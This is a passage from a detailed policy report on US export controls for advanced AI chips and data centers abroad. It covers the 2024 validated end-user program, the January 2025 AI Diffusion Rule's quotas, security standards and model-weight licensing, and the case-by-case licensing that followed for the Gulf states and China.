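Before its first shipment, a supplier had to get a certification from the operator about how the operator would use the items and comply with the program. It also had to notify the operator in writing of what it was sending under the authorization, either for each shipment or for several at once. A company that reexported items to the operator from a third country had to report their quantities and values to BIS every six months.

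Once the chips arrived, the operator could use them only at its own facility in the authorized country and move them only between its own approved locations there. The Emirati company could move 1,000 chips from Abu Dhabi to Al Ain, but not to a new hall in Dubai until BIS had approved that address. The authorization also did not allow it to sell its old chips to a neighbor. Sending a failed board to Taiwan for repair would be a reexport and need its own authorization.

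These limits were tighter than those in the older program, whose members could also use items at a facility over which they had "effective control". BIS left that phrase out of the data center program. Many cloud companies rent space, and it isn't clear whether a rented hall counted as the operator's "own facility". An applicant that rented space would have wanted the approval letter to clarify this.

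The operator's own reports were due on July 15 for the first half of the year and January 15 for the second. As appropriate, they had to include:

- the current inventory of items received under the program
- when the items arrived and who received them
- how the operator was using its computing power
- a list of current customers, with a description of each one's use

The inventory made it harder for chips to disappear unnoticed. If reexporters reported sending 20,000 chips and the operator reported 18,500, BIS would know to ask about the other 1,500. The customer list mattered more for controlling AI training, because it let officials follow changes in who was using the chips after delivery. None of the earlier chip controls gave BIS a routine report of this kind.

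A large training run could, however, start and finish in the six months between two reports. In that time, the 12,000 chips that the Emirati company set aside for the Arabic-language model could perform about 7.5 × 10^25 operations, again at 40 percent of peak. The duty to report material changes promptly should cover a new tenant who takes over most of the site, but it depends on the operator recognizing the change and reporting it honestly.

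### What an inspection could find

BIS could periodically review the operator's records on-site, and the operator had agreed to these visits in its application. Older end-use checks in China often depended on permission negotiated after a suspicion arose, but these inspections did not have to. The host government could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but doing so would put an existing supply of chips at risk.

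Suppose two American officials visit the Abu Dhabi hall in September, after the company's first report. They count the servers and compare serial numbers with the suppliers' notices and the inventory. They check who has entered the hall and who holds administrator accounts. These checks are reasonably conclusive, because a missing server or an undeclared administrator is hard to explain away.

The officials then look at the tenants. The July report lists a cloud customer in Singapore that uses 800 chips, and the contract shows that its parent company is in Beijing. Under the imagined cap of 500 chips, the data center operator has broken a condition of its approval even though no chip has left the building. Counting servers would not have revealed this, but the officials could find it because the operator had to keep logs, identify its tenants and open its records.

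Officials would have had more trouble discovering what the Singapore customer was doing with the chips. Its use of memory and network links might suggest training, and its contract might describe a project, but neither would necessarily reveal the model's purpose. If the customer had hidden its Chinese parent behind several holding companies, even the operator might not have known about the violation. The rule did not specify how far an operator had to trace its customers' ownership, so that would again have depended on the approval letter.

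BIS could respond by suspending the authorization or seeking a penalty, and the committee could remove the company from the list, but the 20,000 chips would stay in the UAE.

### Ten expected applications and no approvals

BIS expected about ten applications as a result of the rule. It did not publish a separate estimate of the work involved, but put the applications under an existing paperwork category that averages 29.4 minutes per submission, or just under five hours for all ten. That is too little time to write ten security files of this kind. The law firm King & Spalding's client alert *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway to Export* more realistically calls the application process "considerable".

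No data center had joined the VEU list by May 17, 2026. All five entries on the list that day were of the "General" type, BIS's name for the older program. BIS had not listed a data center and later removed it either, since the only two amendments to the list after the October 2024 rule removed the Chinese facilities. An operator could receive items under the program only after BIS had listed it, so no chips went to a data center this way in the nineteen months after the rule.

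The public record doesn't show how many companies applied, so it is unclear whether BIS rejected applicants or attracted none. The program's short life in its original form probably explains much of the lack of approvals. BIS replaced its terms in January 2025, after 103 days, with two new kinds of data-center authorization. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the January rule, and it rescinded most of that rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports. Companies had little time to prepare a security file, and their governments little time to negotiate assurances, before the requirements changed.

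Ordinary licenses remained available. The license for Microsoft's data center in the UAE placed restrictions on staff similar to those BIS had suggested for VEU letters. In November 2025, G42 obtained the chips it needed for the first phase of a giant campus in Abu Dhabi, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). No data center had VEU status then, so G42 did not get those chips through the VEU program.

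Under a VEU authorization, officials give up some of the leverage they have when they approve shipments one at a time, and they get regular reports and inspections in return. This may be worthwhile when they know the operator well, but in late 2024 no data-center operator had a record in the program.

### Objections and answers

BIS issued the rule in final form without asking for comments, so there was no published exchange like the one over the October 2022 controls. Paul, Weiss presented the program as a relaxation in the title *US Government Eases Export Control Restrictions for AI Chips*, while King & Spalding stressed the application process and the strict compliance that would follow. Both descriptions are fair, because the program removed the need for individual licenses but added obligations that most licensed buyers had not faced.

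The program's clearest defect was the lack of a fixed security standard. The BIS official Thea Kendler promised easier access for data centers committed to "the highest security standards", but BIS did not specify any. An applicant had to plan its guards, networks and staff checks before learning whether four departments would accept them, so it might spend a great deal on the wrong measures. Two similar companies could also receive different conditions without knowing why, since BIS did not plan to publish the letters setting out those conditions.

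The arguments for BIS's approach justify adding requirements for riskier sites, but they do not explain the lack of a published minimum, which would have let operators start building with some confidence. Data centers vary in what they need to protect. A site that stores the parameters of an advanced model needs stronger defenses against theft than one that processes seismic data, and a standard written for both would be too weak for one or too expensive for the other. Published standards also become outdated as attackers improve. BIS had said that more guidance was coming, and the January 2025 rule did set baseline security obligations, which, according to JD Supra, were to take effect a year later.

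The concern about slow review is harder to assess because there are no completed cases. The nominal 30 days would have been quick for such a complicated application, but the pauses and the wait for government assurances could have stretched the review to many months. The unanimity requirement also made delay more likely, since one doubtful agency could hold up an approval.

A company would go through the review once and could then buy from many suppliers for years. CSIS reports that G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times as much data-center capacity as its agreement with Microsoft provided for. At that scale, one slow approval that covers repeated purchases could easily be better than a long series of licenses. The approval would be much less attractive to a company that wanted a single shipment. A failed VEU request did not create a new license requirement or make the company ineligible for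 ordinary licenses, and a company could apply for VEU status and ordinary licenses at the same time if it could afford the legal fees.

Customers also had reason to object, because twice a year the operator would tell a foreign government who they were and how they used the data center. These customers might include a hospital, a bank or an Emirati ministry. Cloud customers often treat even the size of their computing budget as a trade secret, and some would presumably choose a provider that did not share it with the U.S. government.

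BIS offered partial protection. An applicant could omit customers from its initial list when the law prohibited disclosure, and the half-yearly reports had to contain the listed information only "as appropriate". BIS's rules also restrict the public release of information from license applications. Those restrictions keep the information from competitors and journalists, but the ministry would object to American officials having it at all.

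That objection has no complete answer, because no one can check a limit on who rents computing power without some information about the renters. BIS could have asked for less, for example by requiring names only for customers renting more than a certain amount of computing power. That would have exempted most small customers while still identifying those capable of training a large model. In January 2025 it instead dropped the customer list from applications by companies seeking approval for many countries and kept it for those seeking approval for one.

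## Quotas and security standards in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing power companies could install in most of the world's countries. It went further than any other US regulation in restricting where large AI clusters could be built. Under the 2024 data-center program, officials would have negotiated such limits with one operator at a time. The rule's official text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), instead set the limits in advance, along with a security standard for data centers and a license requirement for models trained with the most computing power.

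BIS never enforced the rule. Exporters had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, but that month BIS told its enforcement officials to disregard the rule and said it would formally rescind it later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The text nevertheless remained in the regulations for more than a year, and the security standard still appears in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, an August 2026 copy of the regulations.

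### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, the most powerful chips needed a license only for certain countries and for companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule required one for every destination, with exceptions based on the buyer's location and where its ultimate parent was headquartered.

The most favored group consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said their governments had measures to prevent diversion and that their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

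A company located and headquartered in this allied group could buy any number of chips without a license if it signed a certificate. The certificate committed it not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group, or rent them to customers headquartered outside it for very large training runs. A German cloud company, for example, could not have let a developer headquartered in Shanghai or Zurich train a frontier model on its machines.

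BIS kept its presumption of denial for Macau and the D:5 countries, including China. Every other country fell into a middle group, which included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The change was largest for countries like Malaysia, where locally owned companies had generally needed no license for H100s.

BIS set all the limits in TPP. The company limits described below are multiples of 15,825, which is nearly the TPP of one H100, so BIS evidently chose a number of H100s and converted it to TPP. A newer chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would count twice as much toward a limit.

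### Small orders and country allocations

A buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per calendar year without a license. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the annual limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

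At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,700 H100s would take nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, so one such order posed little risk of being used to train a frontier model. BIS counted all the subsidiaries of a parent company as a single buyer and excluded sales through distributors, but a buyer could still have used ten shell companies with no visible common owner to collect 17,000 H100s in a year without any license review.

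Larger orders needed a license and counted against a per-country allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, in total for 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume approval until the licensed chips reached that total and then refuse further applications. Each application had to include a purchase order, and licenses generally lasted one year, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy. BIS began posting each country's running total on a web page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which it last updated on February 10, 2025.

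Every country in the group had the same allocation, from Iceland, with about 400,000 people, to India, with 1.4 billion. A government could double its allocation to about 100,000 H100s by giving the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips.

### How much a US cloud company could place abroad

The rule split the Data Center VEU program into two authorizations. One, the Universal Validated End-User (UVEU) authorization, was for companies headquartered in the United States or elsewhere in the allied group. An approved company could build data centers anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries without applying for each shipment. The company that owned the chips had to apply, and any other company that operated them needed a UVEU authorization too.

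In exchange, the company had to keep most of its computing power at home or in allied countries. The shares appear in the regulatory text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). They apply to the combined TPP of all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries own. A US company with one million H100-equivalents would have faced these limits:

| Location | Share of the company's total | H100-equivalents |
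|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50 percent | At least 500,000 |
| United States and allied group together | At least 75 percent | At least 750,000 |
| All middle-group countries together | At most 25 percent | At most 250,000 |
| Any one middle-group country | At most 7 percent | At most 70,000 |

The company could therefore put 70,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, and it would have to spread its full 250,000 across at least four middle-group countries. Once it reached the Malaysian limit, it could add 7,000 more there only after its worldwide total had grown by 100,000. The limits tied expansion in the middle group to construction in the United States and allied countries. A company headquartered in an allied country other than the United States had the same 25 and 7 percent limits but did not have to keep half its computing power in the United States.

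The 7 percent limit applied separately to each company, and UVEU chips did not count against the country allocation. Three US cloud companies of this size could together have put 210,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, more than four times its allocation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) describes partnerships with US-vetted cloud companies as a way for middle-group countries to get around their caps. BIS seems to have intended this, because it wanted American companies to run much of the AI infrastructure in these countries.

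A company with UVEU status also had to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment to a new data center and 60 days before moving chips from one country to another.

### The rising limits for national operators

Each National Validated End-User (NVEU) authorization covered one company in one country. Companies headquartered anywhere except Macau or a D:5 country could generally apply. An Emirati company, for example, could use an NVEU authorization to build a large data center in the UAE without going through an American cloud provider.

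BIS set a limit on each NVEU company's total installed computing power in the country, with increases every quarter through early 2027. The last column of the table shows how long the permitted chips would take to perform 10^26 operations if they all worked on one training run at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Period | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents | Days to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
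| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 73 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 | 49 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 | 37 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | 29 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 | 24 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 | 17 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 | 13 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 | 11 |
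| 2027, all quarters | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 | 9 |

BIS chose these figures to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced training would require. The 2027 limit therefore implies that BIS expected frontier clusters of about 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2026. NVEU companies could have caught up if the largest clusters had grown more slowly than that, and would have fallen further behind if they had grown faster.

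From the third quarter of 2025, a local company with NVEU status could have had a larger site in the UAE than the American cloud company in the example above. The rule also set no limit on how many NVEU companies a country could have. Five of them in the UAE could have owned 1.6 million H100-equivalents by 2027, and none would have counted against the country's allocation of 50,000. The quotas limited how much any one owner could accumulate in a middle-group country, but not the country's total.

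The number of NVEU companies would have depended partly on diplomacy, but the rule was inconsistent about how much. Under one provision, BIS "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving an NVEU, but another made companies from the middle group eligible only if their government had an arrangement with the United States.

### Where large training runs could take place

Most of the quotas allowed enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. Even the 50,000 H100s in a country allocation could finish such a run in about two months if they were all in one place. BIS therefore also restricted runs of this size directly.

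A company with UVEU or NVEU status could not train a controlled model, roughly a closed model trained with at least 10^26 operations, anywhere outside the allied group. It also could not rent computing power for such training to a customer headquartered outside the group, even if the machines were in the United States. Existing controlled models could receive additional training, called fine-tuning, if it took no more than 25 percent of the original operations.

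These conditions controlled where models could be trained more directly than any of the quotas did. An Emirati operator could have owned 320,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi but would still have needed BIS's permission to use them for a nine-day training run. The quotas were mostly a backup that limited what an operator could do if it broke its promise.

The training restriction applied only to companies with one of the two authorizations. To restrict training by a buyer that got its chips under the country allocation, BIS would have had to write a similar condition into the buyer's license.

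The rule also left a large gap below the threshold. The 2024 program had suggested a ceiling on all computing power supplied to customers of concern, but the new rule set none for the two authorizations. Approved operators could rent out chips for running finished models, and the rule did not stop them from renting chips to commercial developers in China for smaller training runs.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had released its V3 model a few weeks earlier. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's method of counting, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A cluster of 50,000 H100s in Johor could have done this training in two days, and these provisions would have allowed DeepSeek to rent it.

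### The security standard due in January 2026

Under the 2024 program, BIS asked operators to describe their security but did not specify what would be sufficient. It then published detailed requirements for both authorizations in Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. Most would have applied from the start, but operators would have had until January 15, 2026, to meet those on baseline data-center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel.

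| Subject | October 2024 program | January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A plan following "relevant NIST standards", which BIS did not name | FedRAMP High, plus nine named controls from NIST's catalog, with a yearly certificate from an accredited outside assessor |
| Buildings | A description of physical security | No windows in server areas, and either a guard patrol around the clock or perimeter alarms with a 15-minute response |
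| Staff | A personnel security plan | Checks on everyone with unescorted access, and exclusion of people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, or for anyone on the Entity List |
| Chinese equipment | A plan to exclude all of it | No dependence on advanced chips or specified network equipment from companies in D:5 countries or Macau |
| Further conditions | BIS could set them individually in an unpublished letter | None for approval as a UVEU; possible for an NVEU, depending on the country's risks |

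FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for its agencies, and High is its strictest level. American cloud companies that served federal agencies had experience with this standard, while an operator in Riyadh would probably have needed outside help and a lot of money to meet it. BIS also required compliance with parts of the Defense Department's construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

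Operators also had to plan for the loss of the chips. They needed procedures to prevent seizure, although BIS did not explain how a private company could stop its own government from seizing the chips. They needed technical means of detecting tampering and a record of who held the chips at each stage of delivery. They had to report any theft or loss in transit within 30 days.

An NVEU applicant had to show it could verify that its chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to messages from nearby secure servers. Because signals travel through optical fiber at a known speed, a chip that responds within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometers away. This check can confirm that a chip hasn't left the area, but not what it is computing.

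The rule also barred operators from having ties to the militaries of countries of concern, including joint research, and required them to report most investments from Chinese companies. Certain publicly traded operators did not have to report stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. Operators also had to follow the US limits on investment in Chinese technology, even if they were not American.

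Officials would have learned more about facilities under the rule than under the 2024 requirements, but less about customers. BIS required each operator to count all its chips, facility by facility, every February 1 and August 1. A separate provision asked for inventory reports on January 15 and July 15, so an operator would have reported much the same chips twice within about two weeks. But BIS dropped the 2024 requirement to describe how customers were using the computing power, and it asked only NVEU companies to list their current customers.

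The published standard solved the main problem with the 2024 program, because an operator could design its building to meet it before applying. But a single standard covered sites with very different needs, and BIS set it at the expensive level suited to a data center that stores a frontier model.

### The license requirement for model weights

BIS put the weights of advanced AI models (their trained parameters) on the Commerce Control List for the first time, in a new entry, 4E091. It did so because weights fit on a few disks, and anyone who steals a copy can remove the model's safeguards and run it on much less hardware than it took to train.

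The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS reasoned that smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would not have worked. It expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities, such as weapons development, considerably easier. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

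BIS explained how to count the operations in a simple network. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a piece of data, and correcting the parameters afterward takes about twice as much work. That makes six operations per parameter for each piece:

training operations = 6 × number of parameters × pieces of training data

Language models are trained on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on about 42 trillion tokens takes 10^26 operations.

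BIS anticipated that a developer might try to stay below the threshold by training a small model on the output of a large one. If more than 10 percent of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If that model was also closed, the developer had to add the operations used to train it.

The threshold would also have risen over time. BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, reasoning that no one would have a reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. In January 2025, BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Each more capable model published after that could have removed some closed models from the control.

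Sending controlled weights abroad required a license, with a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the allied group. Companies headquartered in the group could use a license exception to store the weights in any country except Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as the data center met the three requirements due in January 2026. The exception applied whether or not the data center had UVEU or NVEU status. An American developer that wanted to serve customers from a data center in Kuala Lumpur would have had to bring the facility up to FedRAMP High before storing the weights there without a license.

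Some of the requirements concerned the weights. The operator had to store them on devices shared with no other organization and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those devices. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, reviewed interface. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model take up about 800 gigabytes, so the operator would have needed such an interface for any connection faster than about 50 kilobytes per second, which is less than a chatbot sends to a few hundred simultaneous users.

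The control also extended to training in the United States. BIS added a red flag for American cloud companies that help a customer headquartered outside the United States and the allied group to train a model covered by 4E091. Renting out the machines was still not an export, but sending the finished weights to the customer's parent company would be, and the cloud company could be liable for assisting. Models below the threshold, and those the developer had published, could still be sent abroad freely.

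BIS also extended US law to model weights trained abroad on controlled chips. A Saudi developer that trained a controlled model at home would have needed a US license to send the weights to a customer in Egypt. The rule added no restrictions on ordinary applications and programming interfaces, so users anywhere could still access models over the internet.

### The case for limiting allies and partners

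BIS had based its earlier rules on the danger of even a few advanced chips reaching countries of concern. It justified extending limits to Switzerland and India on different grounds, arguing that every export of advanced models, or of the means to produce them, raised the risk of theft or diversion to some degree, even when the buyer was trustworthy and its government an ally. BIS considered this risk greatest for the newest and most capable models, so it concentrated on clusters large enough to train them.

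BIS also reasoned that if the largest clusters and newest weights spread gradually, officials and developers would have time to learn what each generation of models could do and to prepare safeguards before those models were widely available. For economic reasons, the White House also did not want the United States to "offshore" AI. It described the limits on UVEU companies as a way to keep frontier training at home while the rest of the world used American technology.

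These aims partly conflict. A limit meant to reduce theft should loosen when a site is more secure, but the 7 percent limit stayed the same however well a company protected its chips. The limit makes more sense as a way to keep investment in the United States and its closest allies.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) strongly supported the rule and urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen it, mainly to limit China's access to computing power and reduce smuggling. Anthropic is an American AI developer, so most of the rule's limits on foreign companies would have fallen on its potential competitors.

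### Objections from sellers and governments

Nvidia attacked the rule on the day of its release. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, said the rule would put worldwide sales of American technology under bureaucratic control and that it covered hardware already found in ordinary gaming computers. The complaint about gaming hardware was weaker, because BIS had extended a license exception for chips not made for data centers to nearly the whole world, so gaming cards could generally go to the middle group without a license. The complaint about bureaucratic control was fair, since Nvidia's largest customers in the middle group would have needed BIS's approval, and the agency would have decided how much they could buy.

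Cloud companies worried that customers would turn to China. A week before the rule came out, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, warned on the basis of drafts that it would hand much of the market to Chinese competitors. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the numerical limits on middle-group countries but keep the security standards. He argued that customers would not commit to a supplier unless they were sure it would have enough capacity later.

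As with the earlier delays in the Gulf, the risk of losing customers to Huawei was probably small at first and greater over several years. But the allocations and quarterly limits gave buyers more certainty than they had while their license applications went unanswered. Nobody can say how many countries would have arranged for a second supplier before reaching their limits, because the limits never took effect in practice.

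Smith's proposal would have kept the part of the rule that most directly addressed theft. But it would have removed the only numerical limit on the size of a foreign cluster and left the training ban dependent on operators' honesty and on inspections.

Governments in the middle group objected to their classification. The allied group included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out NATO allies such as Poland, Portugal and Greece. On the day of the rule's release, European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Companies in the excluded EU countries could still have rented computing power in Germany or France for most purposes, but they would have needed American permission to use it for a frontier training run.

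Rhodium Group noted that the rule provided no way for a country to move from the middle group to the allied one. BIS had explained in general terms what it looked for in allied countries, but a government that thought it qualified had no procedure for applying. Such a government could double its country allocation through an agreement with Washington, and its companies could seek NVEU status. Either step might provide enough chips, but the ban on frontier training at home would still apply to its companies.

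BIS's timing made the rule easier to abandon. It issued the rule without first publishing a proposal, then invited comments during the 120 days before companies had to comply. The Federal Register listed only 67 comments by mid-May 2025. Companies and governments that disliked the limits could take their objections to a new administration that had neither written the rule nor begun to enforce it.

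## Licenses negotiated case by case, May 2025 to October 2026

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before exporters had to begin complying. Jeffrey Kessler, who now led BIS, told enforcement officials to disregard the rule in the meantime. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have burdened American companies and hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS promised a replacement but issued no new general rule for data centers abroad until November 2026. Until then, US officials settled the most important chip sales one country or company at a time.

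In practice, the license requirements for the most powerful chips went back to roughly what they had been in late 2023, although the regulations still required a license for every destination. A distributor shipping H100s to a locally owned company in Kuala Lumpur was therefore relying on an official's promise not to enforce the rule. The promise's effect on Chinese subsidiaries abroad was less clear. BIS did not state until May 31, 2026, that the headquarters test had applied all along, even to deliveries in Singapore or Malaysia, according to a summary on Mondaq.

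### Guidance on data centers with Chinese customers

On the day of the announcement, BIS (2025) also issued a policy statement on AI training. BIS called it an update to its earlier advisory opinions, presumably those that treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. It named three activities that might need a license when the customer was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country:

- supplying chips to a data-center company that will train AI models for the customer
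- putting chips that the company already has to that use
- helping with the training, if the helper is a "US person", which includes American citizens and companies

All three need a license only if the person involved knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. For example, the policy statement doesn't require a license if a developer in Hangzhou rents 10,000 H100s in Kuala Lumpur to train a shopping assistant. If the Malaysian operator knows that the model will analyze intercepted signals for the Chinese military, the operator may need a license, because the use of the chips has changed even though they have not moved.

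This test is narrow for general-purpose models, which have no fixed use during training. An operator that can't see its tenant's data will rarely know how the tenant plans to use the finished model. BIS also warned, more broadly, that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, drew attention to this part of the announcement, and its full title includes a warning of greater risk for AI-related exports.

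BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip sellers more practical advice, including 11 new red flags. Some are very broad. A customer raises a flag if it bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or if it bought some and then bought many more. Most companies that have built AI data centers since then fit one of those descriptions.

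A more useful red flag is a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers it is ordering, which suggests the servers are going elsewhere. Another is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS recommended that sellers trace a new customer's ownership, get written statements from the data center, and visit it or send an independent auditor.

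The guidance also recommended extra scrutiny for data centers of 10 megawatts or more. At 700 watts each, 10 megawatts can power at most 14,000 H100s, which would take about seven months to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. The threshold is a sensible line between ordinary server rooms and sites that can train large models, but BIS used it only to tell sellers which sites to examine more closely and set no limit on what those sites could receive.

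BIS also suggested that sellers ask cloud providers to attest that they do not give Chinese-headquartered parties access to advanced chips for training AI models. This went well beyond the license requirement. The operator in Kuala Lumpur could lawfully train the shopping assistant but could not truthfully sign the statement. BIS said that unwillingness to sign might be a red flag, so the guidance may have discouraged rentals that the rules allowed, especially at companies whose suppliers worried about their own liability.

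### The Gulf agreements and the November 2025 licenses

President Trump visited the Gulf the same month. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a policy memo, describes the multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure agreements from that trip as part of an approach it calls "Compute Diplomacy". The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation and presented plans for a five-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. These announcements did not authorize any shipments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were still in group D:4, so their companies needed licenses for advanced chips.

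Commerce approved the licenses six months later, on November 19, 2025, while the Saudi crown prince was visiting Washington. They allowed sales to G42 in the UAE and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

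That is a small part of a five-gigawatt campus. At about 1,400 watts each, 35,000 GB300s draw 49 megawatts before cooling, or 1 percent of the planned total. It is still a lot of computing power. Nvidia's published speeds give each chip a TPP of about 60,000, so one company's approval came to 2.1 billion TPP. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the basic allocation for a whole country through 2027 was 790 million, and an approved national operator could have had at most 1.58 billion at the end of 2025. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. (These figures count each GB300 as one processor. Nvidia also uses the name for a module with two, which would double them.)

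Commerce published almost nothing about the terms. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS was "engaging with the companies" about these, which suggests that some details were still open. The statement gives no standard for guards or networks, no limit on Chinese tenants and no schedule for reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the licenses were stricter than anything in the AI Diffusion Rule or much weaker.

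The approvals also only set limits on purchases, and Commerce did not report how many chips had arrived. In October 2026 Humain expanded its Nvidia deal by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an unnamed American customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). This plan does not show that chips have been delivered, or that a license covers all of them. The same month, Nvidia said that its plans in the region had not changed despite the conflict with Iran (Combs, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*, 2026).

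To promote such sales more generally, President Trump ordered Commerce in July 2025 to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-center equipment, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government can give chosen packages diplomatic and financial support. The program does not replace export licenses, so a package that includes a data center in Riyadh still needs BIS's approval for the chips. Commerce used similar language about the Gulf licenses, promising to support exports of the "American AI technology stack" to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other partners.

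### License-free chips for named companies in the UAE

BIS went further for the UAE in July 2026, when Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country from group D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. BIS still required a license for AI chips going to the UAE unless the final recipient and all end users were on an approved list.

| Approved recipients | Terms for AI chips |
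|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No license; state-owned companies and contractors do not qualify |
| G42 and Core42, an Emirati AI company | No license until April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives further notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license; no expiry date |

The expiry date is tied to an unusual requirement that G42 and Core42 become US companies by April 6, 2027, or reapply to keep their status. BIS also said it would look favorably on license applications involving MGX, another Emirati company, but, as the law firm Steptoe points out, left it off the list.

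Other companies can ask to join. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This process is more political than the four-department review in the Data Center VEU program.

For approved companies, the rule sets no limit on the number of chips, no security standard for data centers and no requirement to report regularly on inventory or customers. BIS usually imposes such terms as conditions on a license, but shipments to these companies no longer need one. G42 may still be bound by commitments in its earlier licenses or in agreements between the two governments. For new shipments, BIS's main leverage over G42 is the approaching expiry date and the possibility of removing the company from the list.

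It is unclear whether G42's tenants must be on the approved list. Every end user of the chips has to be on it, but BIS had long treated rented computing power as a service. On that view, a developer who rents chips from G42 without receiving any hardware is probably not an end user, and G42 could serve companies that are not on the list. The general end-use and end-user controls still apply, including those on weapons and military intelligence.

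BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's military and commercial ties to the United States, its export-control system and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Hindustan Times put it more bluntly in its headline, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026). Support in a war may be a good reason to trust a government, but it is weak evidence of whether a particular data center can keep out thieves or identify its tenants.

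### Conditions for data centers inside China

The case-by-case approach also extended to China, which the 2024 data-center program had excluded along with the rest of group D:5. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. BIS wrote the policy into the regulations on January 15, 2026, without first asking for public comment.

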